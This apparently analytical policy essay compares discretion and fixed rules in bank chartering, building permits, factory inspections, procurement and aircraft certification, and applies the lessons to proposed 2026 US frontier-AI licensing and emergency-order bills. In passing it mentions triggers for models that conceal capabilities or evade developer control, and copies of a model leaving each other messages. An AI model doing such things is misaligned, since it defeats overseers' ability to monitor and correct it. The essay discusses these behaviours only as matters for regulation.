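Bank charters allow a better comparison, because New York replaced discretion with fixed rules in 1838. Until then, anyone who wanted to open a bank needed a special act of the state legislature, and from 1821 the act needed a two-thirds vote in both houses. Supporters expected the two-thirds rule to let through only deserving bankers. *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York* (Bodenhorn, 2006) recounts the critics' reply that petitioners would simply have to win over more legislators, by whatever means. Between 1830 and 1837, the Assembly received 535 petitions, and the legislature passed 53.

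Because charters were scarce, people would pay for them. The bribes whose details became public were usually promises of free shares in the proposed bank, which would be worth something only if the charter passed. Martin Van Buren's Democratic machine, which controlled the legislature, also used bank shares to reward loyal party members. In 1836, about 500 people subscribed for shares in the new Jefferson County Bank. A panel with a five-to-four Democratic majority allocated the shares, and 36 men ended up holding all 12,000. Even the state's bank commissioners, whom the machine had appointed, criticized how such panels had distributed shares that year.

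Legislators decided case by case whether to grant bank charters because they wanted to protect the public from reckless bankers. But according to Bodenhorn, bankers received charters more for their political skill than for their business sense. The legislature's discretion therefore encouraged favoritism and did little to screen out bad bankers.

In April 1838, the legislature passed the Free Banking Act. Anyone with the minimum capital could open a bank and issue paper money. The banker deposited approved government bonds or mortgages with the state comptroller and received printed banknotes in return. The bank had to exchange these notes for coin on demand. If it refused and didn't resume payment within 10 days, the comptroller could sell the collateral and repay the noteholders. The minimum capital was much lower for banks with one or two owners than for those with more owners, so the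 criteria didn't shut out small newcomers.

The legislature chartered no more banks before the Civil War, so its members had no charters to sell. Bodenhorn also argues that officials applying clear rules were harder to corrupt than legislators with a free choice. That is plausible, although officials can also take bribes to ignore clear rules, as some did in the License Division.

An 1828 proposal included free entry and the collateral rule, but Van Buren rejected both because his party would have lost a source of rewards. Free entry passed only a decade later, after a financial panic and an election that the Democrats lost badly. This history is a problem for the advice in *From Principles to Rules* to start AI regulation with broad discretion and move toward rules as best practices emerge. By the time those practices emerge, the officials and companies that benefit from discretion may be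 strong enough to keep it.

### What free entry changed

Bodenhorn's *Free Banking and Bank Entry in Nineteenth-Century New York* (2004) compares counties in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, adjusting for differences such as population and earlier population growth. Massachusetts is a useful benchmark because it granted charters liberally in both periods he studies. From 1830 to 1837, a New York county gained new banks at 0.17 to 0.23 times the rate of a similar Massachusetts county. From 1850 to 1857, under free banking, it gained them at 1.23 to 1.50 times the Massachusetts rate.

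The share of New York counties without a bank fell from 66.1% in 1830 to 5.2% in 1857, but it was already down to 26.8% in 1837, before the reform. Comparing only 1830 and 1857 would therefore overstate the reform's effect. In 1829, the state had created a fund, paid for by the banks, to repay customers of any member bank that failed. This made legislators less afraid of approving a bad banker, so they granted more charters. An agency with discretion can let in more newcomers if something else limits the damage from its mistakes.

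Free entry also produced more banks without a matching increase in bank capital. During the 1850s, bank capital per person grew by about $6 less in a New York county than in a similar Massachusetts county. Bodenhorn thinks the collateral rule was partly responsible, because it required bankers to hold money in low-interest bonds.

Banks with older charters didn't have to follow the collateral rule. In 1849, outside New York City and Albany, they lent $1.80 for every dollar of capital, while free banks lent $1.18. New banks could enter the market but faced a stricter rule than the incumbents. Legislators would put new AI models at a similar disadvantage if they exempted models already on sale from the new criteria.

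### When the approved collateral lost value

Rolnick and Weber (1983), in *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era*, used state auditors' reports to count failures of free banks in New York and in three states that later passed similar laws. They counted a bank as failed only if it redeemed its notes for less than face value, because the laws were meant to provide safe paper money. Many other banks closed but redeemed their notes in full.

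| State | Free banks | Closed | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1838–63 | 449 | 160 | 34 | 8% |
| Wisconsin, 1852–63 | 140 | 79 | 37 | 26% |
| Indiana, 1852–63 | 104 | 89 | 24 | 31% |
| Minnesota, 1858–62 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 56% |

The failure rates leave out banks for which Rolnick and Weber found no redemption records. This matters most in Indiana, where they had records for only 77 of the 104 banks.

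In *The Causes of Free Bank Failures*, Rolnick and Weber argue that falling asset prices explain far more of the failures than "wildcat" bankers, whom historians used to blame. Wildcat bankers issued notes, put the office that redeemed them somewhere remote and then disappeared. To see how falling prices could cause a failure, suppose a bank deposited $100,000 of bonds as collateral and issued $100,000 in notes. If the bonds fell to 80% of their value, they would cover only $80,000 of the notes. If the bank then couldn't pay all the noteholders who asked for coin, the state would sell the bonds at the low price, and the noteholders would lose up to 20 cents on the dollar unless the bank had other assets.

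The collateral rule was meant to protect the public from incompetent bankers. It gave much less protection against a fall in bond prices, which could ruin a competent banker who had followed the rule exactly. It also encouraged banks to hold the same kinds of assets, so one fall in prices could hurt many of them together. Similarly, if every AI developer trains its models to pass the same licensing test, a danger that the test misses could appear in all of them.

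Banks chartered by the legislature had also failed, including eleven in the 1829 fund. Losses from failed free banks were substantial in the 1840s, but Bodenhorn reports that by the 1850s their loss rate was well below that of those eleven. New York therefore reduced favoritism without a lasting increase in losses, at least by this measure. The economy also improved between the two decades, so the rules may not fully explain the decline in losses.

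The harm from bank failures was also limited in ways that the harm from AI failures might not be. In *Banking Instability and Regulation in the U.S. Free Banking Era* (1985), Rolnick and Weber conclude that individual free banks' troubles didn't spread to others, apparently because the rules gave the public enough information to tell sound banks from weak ones. People holding bad notes lost some of their money, and the state had collateral to sell. An 8% failure rate may be tolerable for banks, but it would be far too high for models that could help start a pandemic.

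The banking evidence is therefore fairly strong on favoritism and market entry, since legislators who granted bank charters had much the same incentives as officials who grant AI licenses would have. It is weaker on novel risks. It shows that a fixed safety rule can miss a danger, but not that a state could safely wait for failures to reveal such gaps in its rules for frontier AI.

### Building approvals in Los Angeles

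Some cities approve apartment buildings in two ways. Under discretionary approval, a public body must vote for the project before the developer can apply for a building permit. Under by-right approval, which resembles shall-issue licensing, a project that meets objective requirements skips the vote. By-right approval should be faster, but this is hard to test because cities where housing is in high demand seldom allow it, and usually only for smaller projects, according to UC ITS, a transportation research institute at the University of California. Small projects might get their permits sooner under any system.

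In 2017, Los Angeles began a program that let many large projects near public transit use the by-right route. *Does Discretion Delay Development?* (Manville, Monkkonen and colleagues, 2023) used the program to compare how long roughly 350 apartment projects took to get permits. The projects dated from January 2018 to March 2020, according to the American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA*. By-right projects got their permits 28% faster after adjusting for neighborhood characteristics, and their approval times varied less, according to California YIMBY's *Time is Money, and Money is Housing*. The group campaigns for more housing, and its research director, Nolan Gray, is one of the study's authors.

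The city didn't randomly assign projects to the two routes, so developers with easier projects may have been more likely to choose the by-right route. But the program did allow a comparison between large projects, and the size of the effect is believable. If "28% faster" means 28% less time, Larkspur's five-month wait would shrink by about six weeks. The smaller variation in waiting times might help it more, since a startup can plan around a slow answer more easily than an unpredictable one.

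However, the by-right projects skipped only the vote. They still needed building permits, so the study doesn't show that a city can save time by reducing safety checks. A comparable reform for AI would keep every safety test but stop officials from refusing a model that had passed. The time saved would depend on how much of the wait came from testing. If engineers needed four of Larkspur's five months to test its model, the reform could save at most one month.

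The study also does not measure favoritism, although a process with less variable approval times leaves less room for it. An AI agency that received a dozen applications a year would need 29 years to collect 350 for a similar analysis, and the latest models would have little in common with the earliest.

### Where inspectors choose to look

The best evidence for discretion comes from factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of factories. The regulator normally chose which factories to visit but had to assign the extra inspections at random. The study covered 960 industrial plants (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

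In an earlier version of their paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the program were more than twice as likely as the other plants in the experiment to be inspected and to be cited for violating pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, and compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues suspected that random visits went to the wrong plants, so they built a statistical model of how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. The regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In simulations with this model, the regulator's chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure is less certain than the experimental results because it depends on the model being right. But the experiment and the model both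 suggest that the regulator's choices were valuable, even though its information about pollution was poor.

The study supports giving officials discretion over where to look, which is how they used their judgment while the emission standards stayed fixed. A shall-issue AI law could similarly let inspectors decide which training runs, logs and staff to examine after approval. The study provides little support for letting officials refuse an applicant who has met every standard.

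Inspectors' choice of what to examine also matters most when they can't examine everything. An agency overseeing six developers could visit each one every month, but inside each company its inspectors would face the same problem as inspectors in Gujarat. They would have thousands of test records and time to read only a few. If only one report described agents writing to each other, a random sample would probably miss it.

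The pollution inspectors also knew what to look for, and could measure a plant's emissions against a legal limit. An inspector assessing a novel AI risk may have no way to measure it and no limit to apply.

A regulator that chooses which plants to inspect can also use inspections to pursue a grudge. If one plant gets ten visits and another gets none, an outsider can't tell from those counts alone whether the regulator is targeting well or harassing the first plant. In Gujarat, researchers could check the regulator's choices against pollution measurements. An AI agency would need comparable evidence to show that it had chosen inspections fairly.

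### Public buyers in Italy and Hungary

Governments also decide how much discretion to give officials who buy roads, buildings and services. These decisions are useful to study because the rules often change at a fixed contract value. Contracts just below and just above that value should be similar, so a sudden difference in results is probably due to the difference in discretion.

In Italy, public works above a threshold had to go to an open auction. Below it, officials could more easily hold a restricted auction and choose whom to invite. *The effect of discretion on procurement performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) found that discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly. But the measured results didn't get worse and may have improved, even after accounting for corruption and the efficiency of the courts in each region.

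A builder may win repeatedly because he does good work or because he is a friend of the official who invites him. Since the results didn't suffer, good work seems to have been the more common reason. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* supports this, using confidential police-type records on the firms and officials that Italian authorities had investigated for corruption. It found that a large increase in discretionary procedures during the 2000s led to only a minimal increase in auctions won by investigated firms. That is reassuring, although the records leave out firms that nobody investigated.

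Discretion had worse results in Hungary, where a reform allowed officials to use a high-discretion procedure for contracts below a certain value. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that contract values then bunched below the threshold, which suggests that officials adjusted them to avoid auctions. Using the reform and an economic model, he estimated that discretion raised prices, led officials to choose less productive contractors and benefited firms with connections.

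The disagreement probably reflects differences in who the officials were and what they wanted. Another Italian study, *Procurement with Manipulation* by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, supports this. It found substantial manipulation of contract values to stay just below the thresholds above which discretion is limited, but only in administrations led by appointed rather than elected officials. The head of an AI agency would probably be an appointee, which is a reason for caution, though an Italian procurement office differs greatly from an American safety regulator.

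Officials could manipulate AI thresholds too. An exact threshold constrains them only if they can't also choose the number they compare with it. If a law required full review only for a major change to a model, a friendly official could classify a lab's new version as a minor update, and a hostile one could classify Larkspur's small correction as a new model.

Procurement differs from licensing in two ways that make the favorable Italian results hard to apply. A buyer usually has to choose one winner, while a licensing agency does not. A buyer also eventually learns whether the contractor finished the road and what it cost, and can stop inviting contractors that do badly. An agency that refuses Larkspur a license will never see what Larkspur's model would have done on the market, so its officials could refuse harmless models for years without finding out.

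## Ways to add judgment to fixed criteria

In Gujarat, inspectors chose which factories to visit, while the emission limits stayed fixed. A licensing law can make a similar compromise: it can require officials to approve qualified applicants but give officials a limited way to respond to something the criteria missed. A catch-all clause lets officials refuse an application on a general ground, and a special condition lets them add a requirement to a single application. Independent evaluators take over part of the judgment from officials. Emergency orders let the government stop a model that is already in development or use.

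### Catch-all clauses in nuclear and drug law

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 combines a duty to approve with a broad ground for refusal. Under section 103, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "shall issue" a commercial reactor license to an applicant that meets three conditions. The reactor must serve a useful purpose in proportion to the nuclear material it will use. The applicant must be equipped to follow the commission's safety standards and agree to do so. It must also agree to share technical data. But the same section forbids a license if, "in the opinion of the Commission", issuing one to that applicant would be "inimical" to national defense and security or to public health and safety.

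Section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act similarly requires the FDA to approve a new drug application if none of the listed grounds for refusal applies. The FDA has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, unless the company agrees to more time. Most of the grounds for refusal are fairly specific, such as poor manufacturing controls or misleading labels. The broadest lets the agency refuse if it has "insufficient information" to determine whether the drug is safe. In judging that, the agency may use anything it knows about the drug, including facts the company didn't submit.

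The drug clause is better suited to novel risks because it lets the FDA refuse a drug when it doesn't know whether the drug is safe, whereas the nuclear commission has to conclude that a license would do harm. Early evidence of an unfamiliar danger seldom amounts to more than a doubt. If an AI law borrowed the FDA's wording, the evaluator's note about copies of Larkspur's model leaving each other messages might well show that nobody knew enough to call the model safe, even though it wouldn't prove the model was dangerous.

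The drug clause also gives officials less room to act on a grudge against an applicant, because its grounds concern the drug, its tests and its paperwork. The nuclear clause concerns issuing a license to "such person", so officials can consider who the applicant is, much as they could under New York's A3356. The Atomic Energy Act's safeguard is that five commissioners decide, and no more than three may belong to the same party, so a hostile chair would need two more votes.

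If a clause lets an agency refuse a license for "insufficient information", the agency can always ask for more. No existing test could answer some questions about Larkspur's model, so an official could keep refusing without ever making a false statement. The clause therefore removes the earlier calculation's limit on how much harm an overly strict regulator could do.

Courts only partly restore that limit. A drug company can challenge a refusal in a federal court of appeals, but the court must accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. A nuclear applicant can also get a hearing and then court review, though the phrase "in the opinion of" leaves judges less to check. Neither clause limits how long a refusal lasts. An AI statute could require the agency to name the test or information that would settle its doubt, and could end the refusal after 90 days unless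 the agency made a new finding. The agency could then hold back Larkspur's model for 90 days because of the messages, but it would have to use that time to find out what they meant.

### Special conditions and the Boeing 787

Aircraft regulators have a narrower power to write extra requirements for a single design. A manufacturer whose design meets the airworthiness rules is entitled to a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of the design. If those rules lack adequate safety standards because the design has a "novel or unusual" feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it under 14 CFR 21.16. The FAA normally publishes a draft for public comment, and the final conditions apply to that design alongside the ordinary rules for as long as the certificate lasts.

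When the FAA sets special conditions for a new feature, it must specify what would make the feature acceptable, and a manufacturer that complies is still entitled to approval. The conditions must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules, so officials can't use a new type of battery to justify demanding a far safer aircraft than competitors build. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, and this small catch-all clause keeps the system from being purely shall-issue.

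The FAA had written its battery rules with older types in mind, so in October 2007 it issued nine special conditions for the large lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. Among other things, hazardous gases could not build up inside the aircraft, and the charging system had to prevent overheating. The design also had to rule out thermal runaway, a self-sustaining, uncontrolled increase in temperature or pressure. It happens when an overheating cell heats itself further, which can make the cells around it overheat too.

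The National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 report on a fire in Boston describes how Boeing tried to show that the batteries were safe. Boeing estimated that a cell would vent, releasing gas and smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. It concluded that only overcharging could cause venting with fire, and designed protections against overcharging. It assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent.

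On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston's Logan airport. One of its two large batteries was on fire, less than three weeks after Boeing delivered the aircraft. On January 16, an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing in Takamatsu, Japan, after the other of the 787's two large batteries failed. By then, all 787s combined had flown about 52,000 hours.

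At Boeing's assumed rate, the expected number of events in 52,000 hours was 0.0052. If such events were independent, the chance of two or more was about 0.0052² / 2, or 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was one event per 26,000 hours, roughly 385 times the estimate. Two events are too few to measure the rate precisely, but they were enough to show that the estimate was wrong.

The FAA grounded American 787s on the day of the second event, and regulators elsewhere did the same. The grounding lasted until April, when the FAA approved a redesign with more insulation between the cells and a steel enclosure that vented outside the aircraft. In January 2014, a cell vented in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the damage stayed inside the enclosure.

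The safety board blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and the FAA for not noticing. FAA engineers and Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had both reviewed Boeing's safety assessment without catching the mistake.

The FAA had recognized that the batteries were new and had identified the right danger more than five years before the fire. The special conditions failed when officials accepted weak proof that Boeing had met them. AI officials would have more trouble verifying compliance. Battery engineers can short-circuit a cell on purpose and watch what happens, but nobody has an equally reliable way to provoke a model's worst behavior. It is also unclear what "equivalent" safety would mean for a model. By convention, aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours,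 and the AI bills set no comparable figure.

Still, this approach suits Larkspur's case fairly well. An agency could make Larkspur log and inspect everything that copies of its model write to shared files, and then approve the model. This condition would address the evaluator's note with much less burden than a refusal. Because the agency would publish the condition, outsiders could ask why an established lab with the same feature got easier terms.

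Officials would still have discretion in deciding what counts as novel. A hostile official could find three novel features in Larkspur's file and none in a friend's. The law could reduce this problem by applying each special condition to every model with the same feature, including those already on the market. Delay is harder to fix. Boeing applied for its certificate in 2003 and got it in 2011, which left ample time for public comment, but Larkspur may have money for only a few months. The law could let the agency impose a temporary condition immediately and take comments afterwards, as long as the condition expired on a fixed date.

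### Who licenses the evaluators

The Boeing employees who reviewed the battery for the FAA worked for the company that wanted the approval. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would instead have private outside evaluators, called "independent verification organizations", examine the largest AI developers. The bill would require a license for these evaluators but not for AI models. Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or releasing a frontier model, though the bill gives officials no stated power to reject a complete filing.

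A developer would need an evaluator if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The evaluator would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards kept catastrophic risk acceptably low. The report would go to the company and to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security at the same time, so the company couldn't withhold it. The company would have 14 days to describe in writing what it had done or planned to do about the evaluator's recommendations. The evaluator would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was adequate.

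The evaluator's own license is may-issue. The under secretary would have to write regulations listing the findings needed for a license, "including" that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable levels of risk. The word "including" lets the under secretary add other findings, and the bill doesn't expressly require licensing an applicant that satisfies them all, though it requires revoking a license on certain findings. No applicant can honestly meet the risk standard, since no evaluation plan can ensure that a model is safe. Officials would have to read the standard loosely to license anyone, and could read it more loosely for some applicants than for others.

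This moves the risk of favoritism to the licensing of evaluators. An administration that wanted to help a particular lab could license the evaluators that lab preferred and leave stricter ones waiting, since the bill sets no deadline for deciding an application. It could also block the whole system by licensing no evaluators, because the largest developers' duty to hire one begins up to a year after the under secretary first licenses an evaluator with room for a client.

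A duty to license every qualified evaluator within a fixed period would close both gaps. It would also be less risky than a duty to approve every qualified model, because an incompetent evaluator does harm only if it fails to catch a dangerous model, and the under secretary could order another assessment at any time. The bill already requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report each year on barriers to entry in this market.

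### Who pays the evaluators

Each developer would choose and hire its own licensed evaluator. The bill prohibits paying the auditors who check whether large developers follow their own published frameworks in a way that depends on the result, but this rule doesn't cover the evaluators. The under secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators, which could include the same prohibition.

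Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects competition to reward good evaluators. He argues that no developer wants an evaluator known to be slow or incompetent, and that one doing biased work could lose its license. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets goals and private regulators compete to achieve them. But competition may also reward leniency, because developers may prefer a quick, competent evaluator that tends to give them the benefit of the doubt.

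In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied environmental auditors in Gujarat whom factories chose and paid. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other staff recheck some readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who pays, but an AI law could easily copy the arrangement by collecting a fee from each large developer and letting the under secretary assign evaluators by lot.

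The FRONTIER Act puts some pressure on evaluators to be strict. The under secretary must revoke an evaluator's license if a model the evaluator verified falls short of acceptable safety, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out. Lawsuits are a weaker threat, because people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

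The evaluators' broad mandate helps with novel risks. An evaluator who saw agents writing to each other could report it even if no criterion mentioned messages. Evaluators must send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that new information or "emergent model capabilities" have invalidated an earlier finding. They can also lose their licenses if new technology makes their methods obsolete.

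But Larkspur would have no licensed evaluator, because it is far too small. That saves a newcomer a large expense, but its model gets less scrutiny. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion and still be exempt if it had no revenue, because the bill's requirement applies only to companies that meet both the spending and revenue thresholds. He would apply it to companies that meet either one. He also objects that officials can raise the computing threshold for frontier models but never lower it.

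The bill as introduced would fine a company up to $1 million a day for failing to answer a bad report from the evaluator, but it sets no express penalty for a company that answers by rejecting the advice. In November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The revisions would make the evaluators' findings matter more, but they would also give officials a new power that they could use unevenly.

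### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary of commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The section has no minimum company size, so Larkspur could receive an order if its model was above the computing threshold, even though it would be exempt from the evaluator requirement.

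The secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk, foreseeable and material, that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident of one of three kinds:

- The model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
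- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or a user.

The secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. If the secretary thought there was no time for that, the order would have to include a written explanation. The order would lapse within 45 days, and the secretary couldn't issue another against substantially the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

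The company could request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported the order. After the hearing, or if the company didn't request one, the secretary could issue a final order. The final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons, and a technical assessment if the department had published relevant methods. It would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times, each time with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

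Every order must state what would end it. A company that thinks it has met those terms can ask the secretary to lift the order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. An order also covers modified versions of the model, so a developer couldn't escape it by retraining the model slightly and changing its name. Nvidia did something similar when it adapted its chips to the export limits.

These rules are a large improvement on the Fable 5 directive, which by Anthropic's account gave no specific details. But a secretary with a grudge could still do serious damage with a provisional order, because no court could review it until the secretary issued a final one. The only exception is for claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. Larkspur would argue that the secretary had used a valid power to punish criticism, and it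 is unclear whether the exception covers that. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, Larkspur would have lost up to 45 days of sales and might never have a final order to challenge.

The public might not see a provisional order either. The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and the reasons for lifting any order, but a provisional order goes to congressional committees within three days. The directive against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar provisional order could begin and end without being published.

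The checks inside the department are weak because they depend on the secretary. The secretary must consult the under secretary, but appoints that person and can ignore the advice. The secretary can also pick the officer who conducts the hearing. Only final orders can be reviewed outside the department, by the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days of a lawsuit. The court can overturn an arbitrary order, but the order normally stays in force during the case.

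A *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes section 8 as the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This is meant to prevent another improvised directive, and a company could sue over an order that bypassed the section. But if Commerce cited general concerns about foreign access rather than an imminent catastrophe, it could argue that export law still applied. The provision also does little to protect a company that agrees to an informal request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

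### A kill switch and a judge

Two other proposals would give the decision to someone else. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut these systems down, which is a sensible addition because they couldn't obey an order to stop without it.

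Under a House AI bill, the secretary of homeland security would decide when to use a "kill switch", after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists possible triggers, including a model's attempts to conceal its capabilities or evade a shutdown, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage.

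Anthropic's draft AI safety bill became public on October 16, when Politico reported that the company had been showing it to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department couldn't halt a model itself but could ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. The harm thresholds are close to those of the FRONTIER Act, and the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with Commerce, and the developers they examined could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

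| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| On what finding | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Concealment, evading shutdown, loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
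| For how long | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit in Politico's account | No limit in the press reports |
| Outside review | A court, but only after a final order | No special procedure in Politico's account | The judge decides before the model stops |

The Kill Switch Act has the best triggers for novel risks because some of them concern strange behavior and don't require officials to predict mass death. An official could act on a model that hid its abilities before anyone knew what it would do with them. But the bill might not cover the Hugging Face attack, which inspired it. It covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing, while the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Larkspur would also be exempt until it had $500 million in sales.

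Requiring a judge's approval in advance is the best protection against an official with a grudge. The secretary would have to persuade someone with no stake in the matter before Larkspur lost a day of sales. Approval could be quick, since federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, for up to 14 days. Lack of evidence is a larger problem than delay, because the government might have little to show the judge if the danger was new. Judges also know less about AI than the officials asking for the order, so they might approve almost any request that came with a frightening technical report.

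### Thresholds and misuse

Critics object that 50 casualties or $1 billion is too much harm to require before the government may act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that these are high standards, written by a company the bill would regulate. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that none of the recent AI agent incidents caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

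That comparison is slightly off, because the bills require only a risk of such harm. An official could reasonably argue that hundreds of agents breaking into a company together pointed to something much worse, even though nobody was hurt. But the thresholds do produce some odd results. The secretary couldn't use section 8 against a model with a 90% chance of killing 40 people, because 40 is below the threshold. The expected toll of that model is 36 deaths, yet the secretary could at least argue that the risk was material for a model with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, which has an expected toll of 10. Under the FRONTIER Act's single-incident rule, ten separate cyberattacks that each did $900 million of damage wouldn't count, even though the total would be $9 billion.

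A high threshold does more harm if the law also stops other agencies from acting on dangers below it. Under the FRONTIER Act, other agencies could still use their existing powers against those dangers. Anthropic's draft, as CNA summarizes it, prohibits any other federal department or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. If that summary is accurate, no federal agency could suspend a model that was likely to kill 40 people.

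Anthropic has an interest in this provision because Commerce cut off its models in June without asking a judge. The company told Bloomberg it had been promoting the underlying proposals since June, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. But a newcomer would get the same protection and need it more. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs have done, though "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

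The opposite objection is that cabinet secretaries could abuse an emergency power. They serve the president, who may have friends and enemies among AI companies. Foreign governments worry about this too. Politico cites a Reuters report that, after the summer's sudden restrictions, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in U.S. technology. A hospital abroad that relies on an American model has no vote in American elections, and section 8 gives only the developer the right to ask for a hearing.

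A secretary who wants to stop Larkspur can get around a high threshold by predicting 51 deaths, because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. Independent review would do more to prevent this abuse than raising the threshold to 500. It would also make a lower threshold safer. For example, a law could let the secretary stop a model for a week if it had evaded its developer's controls, with no minimum number of casualties, and require a judge's approval for a longer stop.

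### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the three was law at the start of December. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that the act's provisions could be part of a combined bill eligible for a December floor vote (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

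Trahan's revisions would let stronger state laws survive, whereas the original bill would have blocked new state requirements on developers in several areas. She hadn't released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, the bill's other main author, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

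The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. Anthropic's draft still had no sponsor, as far as public reports show. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

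The new Congress may also consider a much more discretionary system. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that AI companies obtain federal charters and renew them every 10 years, according to Broadband Breakfast. Companies valued at $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval. New York's legislature approved banks in much the same way until 1838.
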